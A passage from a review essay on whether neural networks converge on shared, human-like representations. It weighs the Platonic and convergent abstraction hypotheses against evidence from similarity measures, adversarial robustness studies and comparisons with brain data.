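where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that a positive pair consists of these two observations. Taking the logarithm separates the part that depends on the observations from the part that doesn't:

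$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If thunder and lightning each make up 1 per cent of observations, independent draws would produce that pair 0.01 per cent of the time. If neighbouring observations produce it 0.5 per cent of the time, which is fifty times as often, the pointwise mutual information is the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9. It is zero for two unrelated things.

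The last step connects pictures with text. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and each of these identifies the event, then pictures occur together exactly as often as the events do, and so do sentences. For events $z$, pictures $x$ and sentences $y$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(y_a,y_b)$$

The picture learner and the sentence learner therefore end up with the same similarities, apart from a constant, although neither was trained on the other's data.

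Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that such a distribution isn't a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. The derivation gives a fairly good answer to this objection, because in it the networks converge on a table of similarities calculated from the distribution, which a network can match. The looser statements of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis are still open to the objection.

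### What the derivation assumes

The most important assumption is that observations lose no information about the underlying events, but real observations lose a great deal. A caption rarely gives the position of every leaf, and no photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. They expect models to agree only on the information that their two sources share. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions increased the overlap between language and vision models.

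The derivation also assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a world smooth enough for a network to reproduce the similarities exactly. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact fit exists under a condition that they admit is somewhat strict. It requires, among other things, that no two different events occur together more often than chance, and thunder and lightning do. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and networks could converge without an exact fit, so this gap in the proof does not refute convergence.

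The result also depends on the type of contrastive learner. Shi and colleagues analysed an idealised world in which two learners with different contrastive objectives see the same data. With enough examples, the learners rank the distances between items in the same order, but one objective distorts the distances relative to the other, so their sizes never match. In simulations with eight test items, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the full order after about 270 million examples, and 94 of 96 did after about 17 billion.

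Huh and colleagues give colour as a real example. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs and built a map of colours from those counts alone. They built other maps from the way language models represent twenty colour words. All the maps roughly matched a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. The example is useful because pictures and text are such different sources. But people with colour vision wrote the text, and cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes, so some of the match with human perception was already in the data.

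### The shuffled baseline

The 2026 dispute began with a problem in the measurements. Bigger networks usually have longer lists of numbers and more layers, and both can raise similarity scores even when the networks aren't converging. In the Wikipedia comparison, the lists had up to eight times as many numbers as there were items, and at that length two unrelated networks can score high on centred kernel alignment (CKA) by chance. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck.

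Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired each image with a random caption, recalculated the scores, again took the best match over all layers, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, and rescaled the real score $s$:

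$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes about 0.17. A score at or below the threshold becomes zero, and perfect agreement remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that measure depends only on the number of neighbours and items. The models did not agree on distances, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis as a refinement of the original, in which networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the whole layout.

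Huh and colleagues had already found only a very weak trend with CKA, which was one reason they chose nearest-neighbour overlap. They argued that the exact similarity a model assigns to two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a fair reason to choose a local measure, but the derivation implies that models will agree on every similarity, including that one. The evidence therefore supports a considerably weaker form of convergence than the endpoint the theory describes.

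### Did the correction remove too much?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that the correction can hide a real trend. The chance level of CKA is higher in layers that spread their activity over more dimensions. When researchers set the threshold by shuffling the data and taking the maximum over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level determine it, even if the best real match is elsewhere. For a larger model, the correction can then remove more than the gain in actual similarity.

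Researchers tested four families of language models by correlating model size with each model's highest CKA score across all its layers. A correlation of 1 means that every larger model scored higher.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. This is a strong reason not to treat the vanished trend as evidence that overall layouts have stopped converging. It supports convergence less strongly, because two families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend.

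They also found that the trend in BLOOMZ models depends on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme values from the network activity before comparing models. With the same trimming, larger BLOOMZ models scored higher at the middle layer on both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. Without it, both trends reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92 respectively. Until researchers know which choice is right, these trends shouldn't count as strong evidence for or against convergence.

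*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, besides one being local and the other global, the two measures differ in whether they count the strength of relationships. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a minimum spanning tree, which joins all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length of links. Comparing which links two models share tests structure across the whole collection but ignores the lengths of the links.

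This overlap generally rose with capability, even after correcting for chance. It fell sharply when You and colleagues also required the links to have similar lengths. With the test set so that a 1 per cent difference in length cut a link's weight by nearly two-thirds, less than 6 per cent of the original score remained. A stricter test is bound to lower the score, but the rise with capability also flattened, which is better evidence that distances are converging much less than relations.

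The relations measured may not be global. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of those shared by vision and language models, so the tree mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result.

### How fine the agreement is

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Among 1,024 Wikipedia images, the closest match to a photograph of a sports car might just be another vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images with captions, and the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest match might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption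 about the same make of car.

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models also held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. The two kinds of model thus share broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in overlap between vision and language models at least partly to the finer scale of comparison. That describes the fall well, but pairs of the same kind still overlapped at the finer scale, so the difference between vision and language models there appears real.

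Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap in agreement between vision and language models. On a separate set of labelled photographs, longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at roughly 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models. When they measured capability by reasoning and general knowledge, agreement with vision models no longer rose as the original trend predicted, but the trend partly continued with measures closer to text prediction. They kept the set of vision models fixed, so improving vision and language models together might still increase agreement.

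### The resemblance of untrained models

Shuffling can remove accidental similarity, but not the similarity that arises because two networks of similar design process the same input. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared fourteen language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with random weights in place of the trained ones. The untrained models resembled one another more than the trained models did, with an average CKA score of 0.864 against 0.612. Their nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 against 0.435. With five neighbours among 800 problems, chance overlap would be below 1 per cent, so accidental similarity cannot explain the untrained models' score.

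Usama and Chang conclude that much of the resemblance between language models comes from their shared transformer design, and that training pushes the models apart as they specialise. This seriously weakens the case for treating a high similarity score between two language models as evidence that both have learned the structure of the world. Trained models may still have learned something in common, because they could lose similarity inherited from their design while gaining similarity from learning. The conclusion also applies less directly to comparisons where one network receives images and the other receives captions.

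The trained models also resembled one another more on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA score of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This pattern held for three of the four sets of problems, though very weakly for one, and reversed for mathematics. If models converge because they represent reality accurately, they should usually be most alike on the problems they get right.

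### A shared list of attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why models could agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They propose that the models share a sparse table of objects and attributes, in which a lemon is yellow, sour and a fruit, and a canary is yellow and a bird. Each network represents an object roughly as a weighted sum of its attributes, with weights that depend on the network's design, data and objective.

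Two networks can then both place lemons close to limes, which share many attributes, but place lemons at different distances from canaries because one network gives colour more weight. Bangachev and colleagues found support for this account using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a small number of active features. These features often matched better across models than the original activity did. Models also matched better on common words than on rare ones, as expected if part of the mismatch is error from training on too few examples.

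This fits most of the 2026 results, and it means models could share features even if their similarity scores are modest, much as feature weighting explained part of the gap between networks and people. It doesn't establish whether humans use those shared features too.

### From models to people

These comparisons are only between models, not between models and people. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that agreement among models also doesn't settle what the models represent. For example, a pattern of activity might appear whenever a network is shown a dog, and sometimes when it is shown a horse in bad light. The pattern could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or anything that looks like a dog. A second network that responds the same way would match the first on either interpretation. Landau and Keren think that choosing between these interpretations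 requires knowing how the rest of the network uses the pattern.

The hypothesis can be read modestly, as the claim that models are approaching a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, or more strongly, as the claim that they are recovering the structure of reality itself. The modest reading is enough for the convergence claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis, and is much easier to defend.

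To conclude that this shared picture is also human-compatible, we have to assume that brains model the same statistics. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks substantially resemble brains, and suggest that both face the same problem of extracting structure from sights, sounds and language. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the assumption explicit by treating brain activity as a third projection of the same reality, alongside images and text. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, whatever pushes models towards it should also make them more like brains.

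The premise is reasonable for everyday objects, but the derivation doesn't establish it. The pointwise mutual information of two events depends on how often they occur together in a learner's experience. A child learns about stoves partly from heat and pain, and sees the same few rooms thousands of times, while a vision model trains on single images of millions of rooms. Even learners that lost no information would learn different similarities if they experienced different mixtures of events. Huh and colleagues also mention that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

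With that premise, the Platonic view predicts that as general models improve, their raw similarities will move towards human ones until they reach the limit set by the information that models and people share, and that differences between training objectives will matter less. This prediction is more demanding than that of the theory of natural latents, which requires only that human concepts be recoverable from a model.

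## The case that convergence depends on shared data, scale and learning pressures

Researchers have mostly compared networks that learned by similar methods from photographs and text that people produced. The networks may agree because of these shared conditions, and their agreement could disappear if the conditions changed.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, named this view in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026). It holds that different learners arrive at the same abstraction when they face similar pressures in similar environments. On this view, convergence can be real and useful, yet fail when the architecture, objective or optimisation method changes. Kulveit considers the hypothesis less ambitious than the natural abstraction hypothesis and more likely to be true.

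### Sharks, dolphins and squid

This argument is based on an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but look alike, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water but have no spine, and they look very different from sharks. Biologists call this kind of dependence contingency.

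By analogy, learners should converge when they have similar data, pressures and tasks, and few good solutions to choose from. Some of these pressures are the same everywhere. Computation always uses energy, so every learner gains by compressing what it knows. Kulveit therefore expects almost anything that models the physical world, including animal brains and video compression software, to treat it as containing separate objects.

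The environment varies more from learner to learner. Kulveit divides it into four layers and uses visiting aliens to illustrate what each would contribute:

- Physics: aliens in the same universe should discover arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects and causal structure.
- Scale: human models of the world centre on about a metre, a second and a kilogram. Aliens of a similar size in similar surroundings should also have categories like solids, liquids, containers, tools and obstacles.
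- Senses: a learner that relies on vision will form different abstractions from one that relies on sonar or smell.
- Human-made data: aliens who studied Earth, or trained on human data, should also acquire apples, chairs, money, smiles and promises.

A learner that shares only some of these layers should share only some human concepts. A network trained purely on simulations of galaxies has physics in common with people and almost nothing else, so it might represent gravity, but the concept "chair" would be useless to it. A language model is nearly the opposite, since it learns from a huge amount of human-made data but has no senses. A vision model and a language model that represent chairs similarly share the last layer, so their similarity is weak evidence about what the galaxy network would learn.

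Kulveit also expects higher-level abstractions to depend on lower-level ones, just as the shark's shape depends on the spine. If so, two learners that differ early on might never learn the same later concepts, however capable they become.

### What convergence is evidence of

Kulveit accepts that natural latents are one source of convergence. But a finding that similar learners share a concept fits the natural abstraction hypothesis and the view that convergence depends on shared data, scale and learning pressures equally well. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the learners and see which concepts they still share.

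Some readers of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that the structure of the world could be separated from the pressures on a learner. One compared the problem to flight, arguing that the repeated evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flying possible are part of the same phenomenon. This is a good objection to a sharp contrast, since the world creates many of the pressures on a learner. However, physics explains why flying animals need wings, but not how those wings are built. A bird's wing is a modified forelimb, for example, while an insect's is not. Human concepts could be ones that every learner needs, or they could depend on the learner's history, as the anatomy of a wing depends on ancestry.

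### Pictures that fool a classifier

Kulveit's main example comes from image classifiers, networks that assign pictures to categories. They agree with people about most ordinary photographs. But an attacker can usually alter a picture of an apple so slightly that a person would barely notice, and make the classifier confident that it shows a toaster. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Kulveit concludes that the classifier learned a somewhat different concept of "apple" that happens to match the human one on ordinary photographs.

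Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to bring a classifier's concepts closer to human ones. People see objects at many distances and with constant small eye movements, while a classifier usually sees one sharp, still image. Their network received four copies of each small picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise and small shifts, and classified them all together. They also combined the predictions of the network's intermediate layers, because when an attack fooled the last layer, most of the earlier ones usually still classified the image correctly.

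A standard attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under such attacks, their best system without special training against them reportedly classified about 72 per cent of pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 48 per cent on the harder CIFAR-100. The changes needed to fool their network seemed meaningful. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and added spikes.

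Kulveit takes this to show that learners trained on internet photographs converge on human-like concepts of mountains and elephants only if their architecture has to work across scales. The example has three problems, though it is appealing because a single design choice seems to explain the difference between human and machine concepts.

The most serious problem is that the network was much less robust than it seemed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the network's randomness and its method of combining predictions had hidden its weak points from standard attacks. They designed attacks against a version that averaged the predictions, then used the resulting pictures on the real network. With this and other known techniques, they reduced accuracy under attack from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10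 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. Some of the changes that fooled the network looked meaningful, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not.

The cloud and the elephant also came from a much looser test, in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed changes of up to 128 out of 255, sixteen times the standard limit. The pictures show that large changes can follow human concepts, but adversarial examples are a problem because small changes can alter a model's answer.

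Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable pictures of the intended objects from a set of seven standard classifiers, without changing the networks. They did this by building the alterations as a sum of patterns at every resolution, from a single pixel to the full image, and adding noise and small shifts during the search. So a meaningful-looking change may reflect how the attacker searched as much as what the network learned. In the multi-resolution network, the search has to pass through the shrunken copies of the image, which probably has a similar effect.

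The part of the example about ordinary classifiers still holds, and it supports the claim that agreement with people can be fragile. But Kulveit's explanation of what was missing is much weaker than it looked, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doesn't mention the re-evaluation.

### Does robustness bring human concepts?

Adversarial training is a more reliable defence. During training, developers generate pictures altered to fool the network and teach it to label them correctly. This makes networks considerably more robust, so it is a better test of whether changing the learning pressure can bring a classifier's concepts into line with human ones.

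Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined everything that a network would accept as, say, a cat. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90 per cent confident, then repeated this to collect many such images. To measure how widely the images varied, they used the participation ratio:

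$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation along direction $j$. If the images vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, $d$ is 10.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one category had a participation ratio (a measure of how many dimensions the images effectively span) of about 10, while the images that an ordinary network assigned to that category had one of about 3,060. The network therefore classifies an enormous range of images as cats, for example, and nearly all of them look like noise to a person. Training on a different objective did not narrow the range. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, matched a similarly vast range of images to each description and an equally vast range to a string of gibberish.

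Among 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of inputs. The most robust network still had a participation ratio (a measure of effective dimensionality) of about 250, but a few of its narrowest categories yielded recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer. Salvatore and colleagues call these cases "sparks of alignment".

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap because it counts only photographs of cats for the human figure. People also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with a lot of added noise, so including those would raise the figure. But the noise images are strong evidence of a difference even without the comparison.

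Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, directly compared people with four leading classifiers made robust by adversarial training. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for pictures that the two confidently placed in different categories, such as lion and race car, using an image generator to keep the pictures object-like. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

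Each classifier matched the human choice 49 to 51 per cent of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted it 85 to 87 per cent of the time. The average across the four classifiers had to be about 50 per cent, because each picture compared two of them and a person's choice could match only one. One classifier could still have matched people's choices much more often than the others, but none did. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers stayed near 50 per cent.

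The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, are easier to interpret. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67 per cent of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between how robust a classifier was and how often it agreed with people.

This is good evidence that a pressure towards robustness doesn't by itself produce human categories. It is weaker evidence on whether people have their own hidden weak points, because nobody can search an individual brain for failures the way they can search a classifier. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that these classifiers do one narrow task, and that more general learners would match human categories better.

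### Observers with different purposes

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. A learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and someone who has never come across a laptop will have no concept of one. Limits on memory and differences in goals should matter too.

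The essay illustrates this with a small game. The board is a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, and a player can move a cursor and flip the colour of the pixel beneath it. Suppose the player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A player with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but one that must use a short program needs just two categories, "top half" and "bottom half". If another player must keep its program equally short but scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle, it will learn "rim" and "middle" instead, although it sees the same board.

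If natural abstractions appear only when learners have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, the hypothesis nearly reduces to the claim that identical systems think alike. The essayist offers to take any proposed natural abstraction and design a system that lacks it.

A defender of the hypothesis answered in the comments that only a shared environment is essential. Different senses delay convergence but do not prevent it, the defender argued, since humans cannot see infrared or radio waves but still came to find both concepts useful. Goals can also differ, as long as they reward general-purpose capability and the system achieves it. The defender said that finding capable systems with different goals that did not converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis.

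The defender mainly argues that a system has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation. Reasoning about every pixel or atom separately is correct but takes a lot of computation, while using a poor abstraction takes little but gives wrong predictions. On this account, natural abstractions form a separate set, and weaker or narrower systems use different parts of it.

That is the limited-stock reading of the hypothesis, and the pixel game fits it well. Neither player needs general-purpose capability, so each learns only the categories that serve its own score. Another commenter pointed out that if both played on the same board, each would benefit from learning the other's categories, because it would have to predict the other's moves. An AI system that works among people is in a similar position, which is a good reason to expect it to learn many human concepts.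 But on this argument the concepts are useful because humans are part of the environment, which is a weaker claim than that they would be useful anywhere.

### Human instruments and the gas

Defenders of convergence often answer that narrow datasets produce narrow concepts, and that a network trained on everything would learn the structure of the world. Critics reply that even a pooled dataset is collected with human instruments and reflects human choices about what to measure. Cameras and microphones suit human senses, satellites photograph regions that somebody wanted to study, and medical scans reflect the diagnoses that doctors make. Adding more of this data covers more of the world but doesn't remove the influence of those choices.

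The critics are right that agreement among models trained on data selected by people cannot show what a very different observer would learn. But a photographer's taste affects how often dogs appear in a dataset much more than whether a dog's legs move together with its body. Selection bias should therefore affect which concepts a model learns, and how much weight it gives them, more than whether those concepts describe anything real.

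Critics also question the standard physical example of a natural abstraction, a gas. Its entropy is roughly the number of microscopic arrangements that fit its large-scale description. To calculate it in classical physics, physicists must divide a continuous range of positions and speeds into cells, and classical physics doesn't dictate the size of the cells. If they track every detail instead, the entropy never increases. Temperature also has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of light can both have a temperature. Critics conclude that these supposedly natural variables depend partly on the level of description the observer chooses.

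The objection about cells hardly applies to temperature, because temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, and for a fixed number of particles, changing the cell size just adds a constant to the entropy. It also doesn't matter that different materials can have a temperature, since Wentworth and Lorell's conditions concern how the parts of a system relate to one another, whatever those parts are made of. The observer does have to ignore the molecular detail, but because of chaos, any physical observer has little choice but to do so.

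A better reason for caution is that the gas is an unusually easy case because it has a vast number of interchangeable parts. Chairs and promises are not like this, so success with gases is weak evidence that human concepts in general work the same way.

### Universal pressures and preferred measures

One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* thought that the natural abstraction hypothesis needs only two pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, and that both are close to universal. The commenter added that if convergence required much more than these, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting. Kulveit also treats the pressure to save computation as universal, so the disagreement is about how far these two pressures narrow the possible abstractions and how much still depends on architecture and data.

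Another commenter objected that natural categories rely on a preferred measure of similarity. People often think of a concept as a cluster of similar things, and which things cluster together depends on how one measures similarity. Colours that are close when described by their amounts of red, green and blue can be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Two learners might share clusters only because they happen to measure similarity in the same way.

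Defenders answered that information-theoretic definitions avoid this problem. The mutual information between two variables doesn't change when each is relabelled by a reversible function:

$$I(f(X);\,g(Y)) = I(X;\,Y)$$

Switching between sets of colour coordinates is reversible, so it loses no information. One defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis illustrated this with dots drawn from two overlapping sources and then smoothly warped until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the picture still involves two sources, and a learner could in principle recover them.

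This is a strong reply to the objection about coordinates, but the formula does not cover a black-and-white camera, which loses information irreversibly. The defender also conceded that the warped dots were too hard for human vision to sort out, even though the warping preserved all the information.

The two defences conflict here. Pressure to save resources is supposed to make learners use natural abstractions, but the effort needed to find or use an abstraction depends on the learner's hardware and on how its data arrive. The information-theoretic definitions don't depend on a preferred measure because they ignore that effort. All learners may well face pressure to predict and to save resources, but which abstractions save resources differs between learners.

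If convergence depends on shared data, scale and learning pressures, human-likeness should rise while models become more capable through the kinds of data and pressures that people share. It could fall when developers change the objective, even if capability keeps rising. Concepts that depend only on physics should survive the most changes, while "chair" and "money" should be among the first to disappear. Strong evidence against this view would be a learner that arrived at detailed human categories despite having different data, senses and objectives. Almost any other result can be explained afterwards by some difference in pressures, so proponents need to specify in advance which pressure matters for a given concept.

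## Whether a stall or fall in human-likeness counts against the hypothesis

The shape of a plot of human-likeness against capability should depend on which view of convergence is right. Chris Olah, who researches interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), guessed at the shape of a closely related curve in about 2017, before there were good measurements. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

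### Olah's curve

The curve shows how easily people can understand models as the models get stronger. The simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand because anyone can read their few coefficients. Somewhat stronger networks are much harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and instead use confused concepts that only roughly match them. As networks get stronger still, their concepts become crisp and recognisable. Olah expected this to continue until about human level, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien.

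A model can be easy to understand without being human-like. A linear regression is easy to understand because it is small, whether or not people think in its terms, and a patient researcher might understand a crisp concept that nobody had used before. The start of the curve therefore has little bearing on the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the later rise and fall have a lot.

Any rise towards human concepts gives the hypothesis some support, because it means networks get better at their tasks as their concepts become more human-like. Whether human-likeness should then level off or fall, and at what point, depends on how strong the hypothesis is. If there is a unique set of natural abstractions and people have it, human-likeness should level off near the top, at least for ordinary objects. If there is only a limited stock of useful abstractions, raw similarity may drift down as a model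 acquires ones that people lack, but the human ones should still be recoverable. A fall counts more against the Platonic view, which predicts that the raw similarities themselves will keep rising. If convergence depends on shared data and learning pressures, human-likeness can start to fall at any point, including far below human level.

In the forum discussion *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah later warned readers not to take the curve too seriously, because it came from unsystematic impressions of image networks. A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one. AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, is noticeably easier to understand than the network with one hidden layer, and the later InceptionV1 is easier still. Confused concepts could explain this pattern, but the weaker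 networks may also have memorised more of their training data. They may also rely more on superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

In the same discussion, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that the curve applies to language models at all, because the smallest, single-layer ones are easier to interpret than large ones. A defender of the curve can reply that the larger models were still in the confused stage, but that reply would fit almost any result. The curve is useful for deciding what to look for, but it isn't evidence that human-likeness rises or falls.

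### What image models show

One of the earliest falls was in how well networks match human judgments of basic visual similarity. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) compared 722 image classifiers with human judgments of small patches of photographs. The judges saw a patch and two distorted copies, perhaps one blurred and one noisy, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. A network's score was roughly the percentage of human choices that matched the distances between its representations of the patches. An untrained network scored 64.3, and because the judges often disagreed, no network could score above 73.9.

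Scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, the photograph-labelling test, until accuracy was somewhere between 20 and 40 per cent, and then fell. ResNet-6, a very shallow network, scored 69.1, while EfficientNet-B5, which labelled 66.3 per cent of the images correctly, scored 67.2. EfficientNet-B5's lead over an untrained network was therefore about two-fifths smaller than ResNet-6's. Networks at the peak mislabelled at least three images in five, far more than a person would even with the tiny images the networks were given, so the fall began much too early to be Olah's alien stage.

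A decline in how well networks predict brain activity is more relevant, and it begins later. Drew Linsley, a vision scientist at Brown University, and colleagues first reported this decline in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023). *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) described similar reversals on three benchmarks.

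The first benchmark uses recordings of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the object-recognition region. As networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 per cent, the best predictions of the neurons' responses improved until they explained about half of the variation. Among more accurate networks, the best scores were lower.

In the second, monkeys looked at different parts of the same photographs, and Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from a standard library. Of these, 111 labelled images about as accurately as people, and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses only about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

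The remaining benchmark uses people instead of monkeys. Players of an online game highlighted the parts of a picture they thought most useful for recognising the object, and Linsley and colleagues compared the resulting maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A network trained to resist adversarial examples matched best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. The match dropped steeply among more accurate networks.

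The trend lines for these benchmarks follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, so they show a falling ceiling and not a decline in every accurate network. Published networks also differ in many ways besides accuracy, including their data, design and training recipe. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, reduced this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. They measured the neural match in four visual areas, and the behavioural match by checking whether networks confused the same objects as primates did. A score of 1 means the highest score possible given the noise in the data. The curves they fitted were

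$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training, in units of ten trillion operations. Behavioural match keeps growing towards 1, while neural match levels off at 0.48. Networks that learned without labels showed the same split.

The behavioural curve is less encouraging than its endpoint suggests, because $C$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/0.06}$, or about 100,000, to halve the remaining gap. Gokce and Schrimpf also caution that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. But their neural result is a stall, whereas Linsley and colleagues found a fall. This difference suggests that changes in how developers train networks may have caused some of the fall.

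The split between brain and behaviour is only mild evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the boundaries systems draw between objects, and two systems could draw the same boundaries but encode them differently. The neural score also includes early visual areas, which process basic visual information rather than whole objects. Of the four areas, scale improved the match to these early ones least and the match to the inferior temporal cortex most.

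### What brain scans and language models show

Studies that use human brain scans have found a much more favourable trend. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with scans of people looking at photographs. The vision models received the same photographs and the language models received captions. Better models matched the scans more closely. The correlation between performance and brain match was 0.53 for vision models and 0.89 for language models.

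Shen and colleagues describe the trend as one of diminishing returns, in which brain match improves less and less as models get better. Their fitted equation for language models implies the opposite, because it makes performance depend on the logarithm of the brain match:

$$\text{performance} = 73.43 + 19.06 \ln(\text{match})$$

A ten-point increase in performance is therefore associated with a match about 1.7 times as high, whatever the starting performance. A straight line fits almost as well, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain, but neither fit levels off.

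There are two reasons to be cautious about the high figure for language models. First, the people in the scanner were looking at pictures, not reading, so the figure reflects how well the models capture the meaning of visual scenes, as *Alignment between Brains and AI* acknowledges in its published abstract. Second, the measure was CKA, which can give wider networks higher scores by chance.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of scans but avoided much of that problem by reducing every vision model to 300 components before fitting a regression, so that wider models had no advantage. Models that did better on ImageNet still predicted brain activity better, and they also resembled one another more. In visual areas that respond to bodies, the typical model reached about 60 per cent of the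 best possible score. Models that did well had a lower local dimension, meaning that an image's close neighbours varied in fewer independent ways.

These results don't directly contradict the fall Linsley and colleagues found. A correlation across weak and strong models can be clearly positive even if human-likeness falls among the few strongest, and neither study of human scans fitted a curve that could turn down. Recordings from monkey neurons and human scans also measure activity at very different scales, since a scan averages over a great many neurons. But the scan results count against the idea that human-likeness generally falls as vision models improve.

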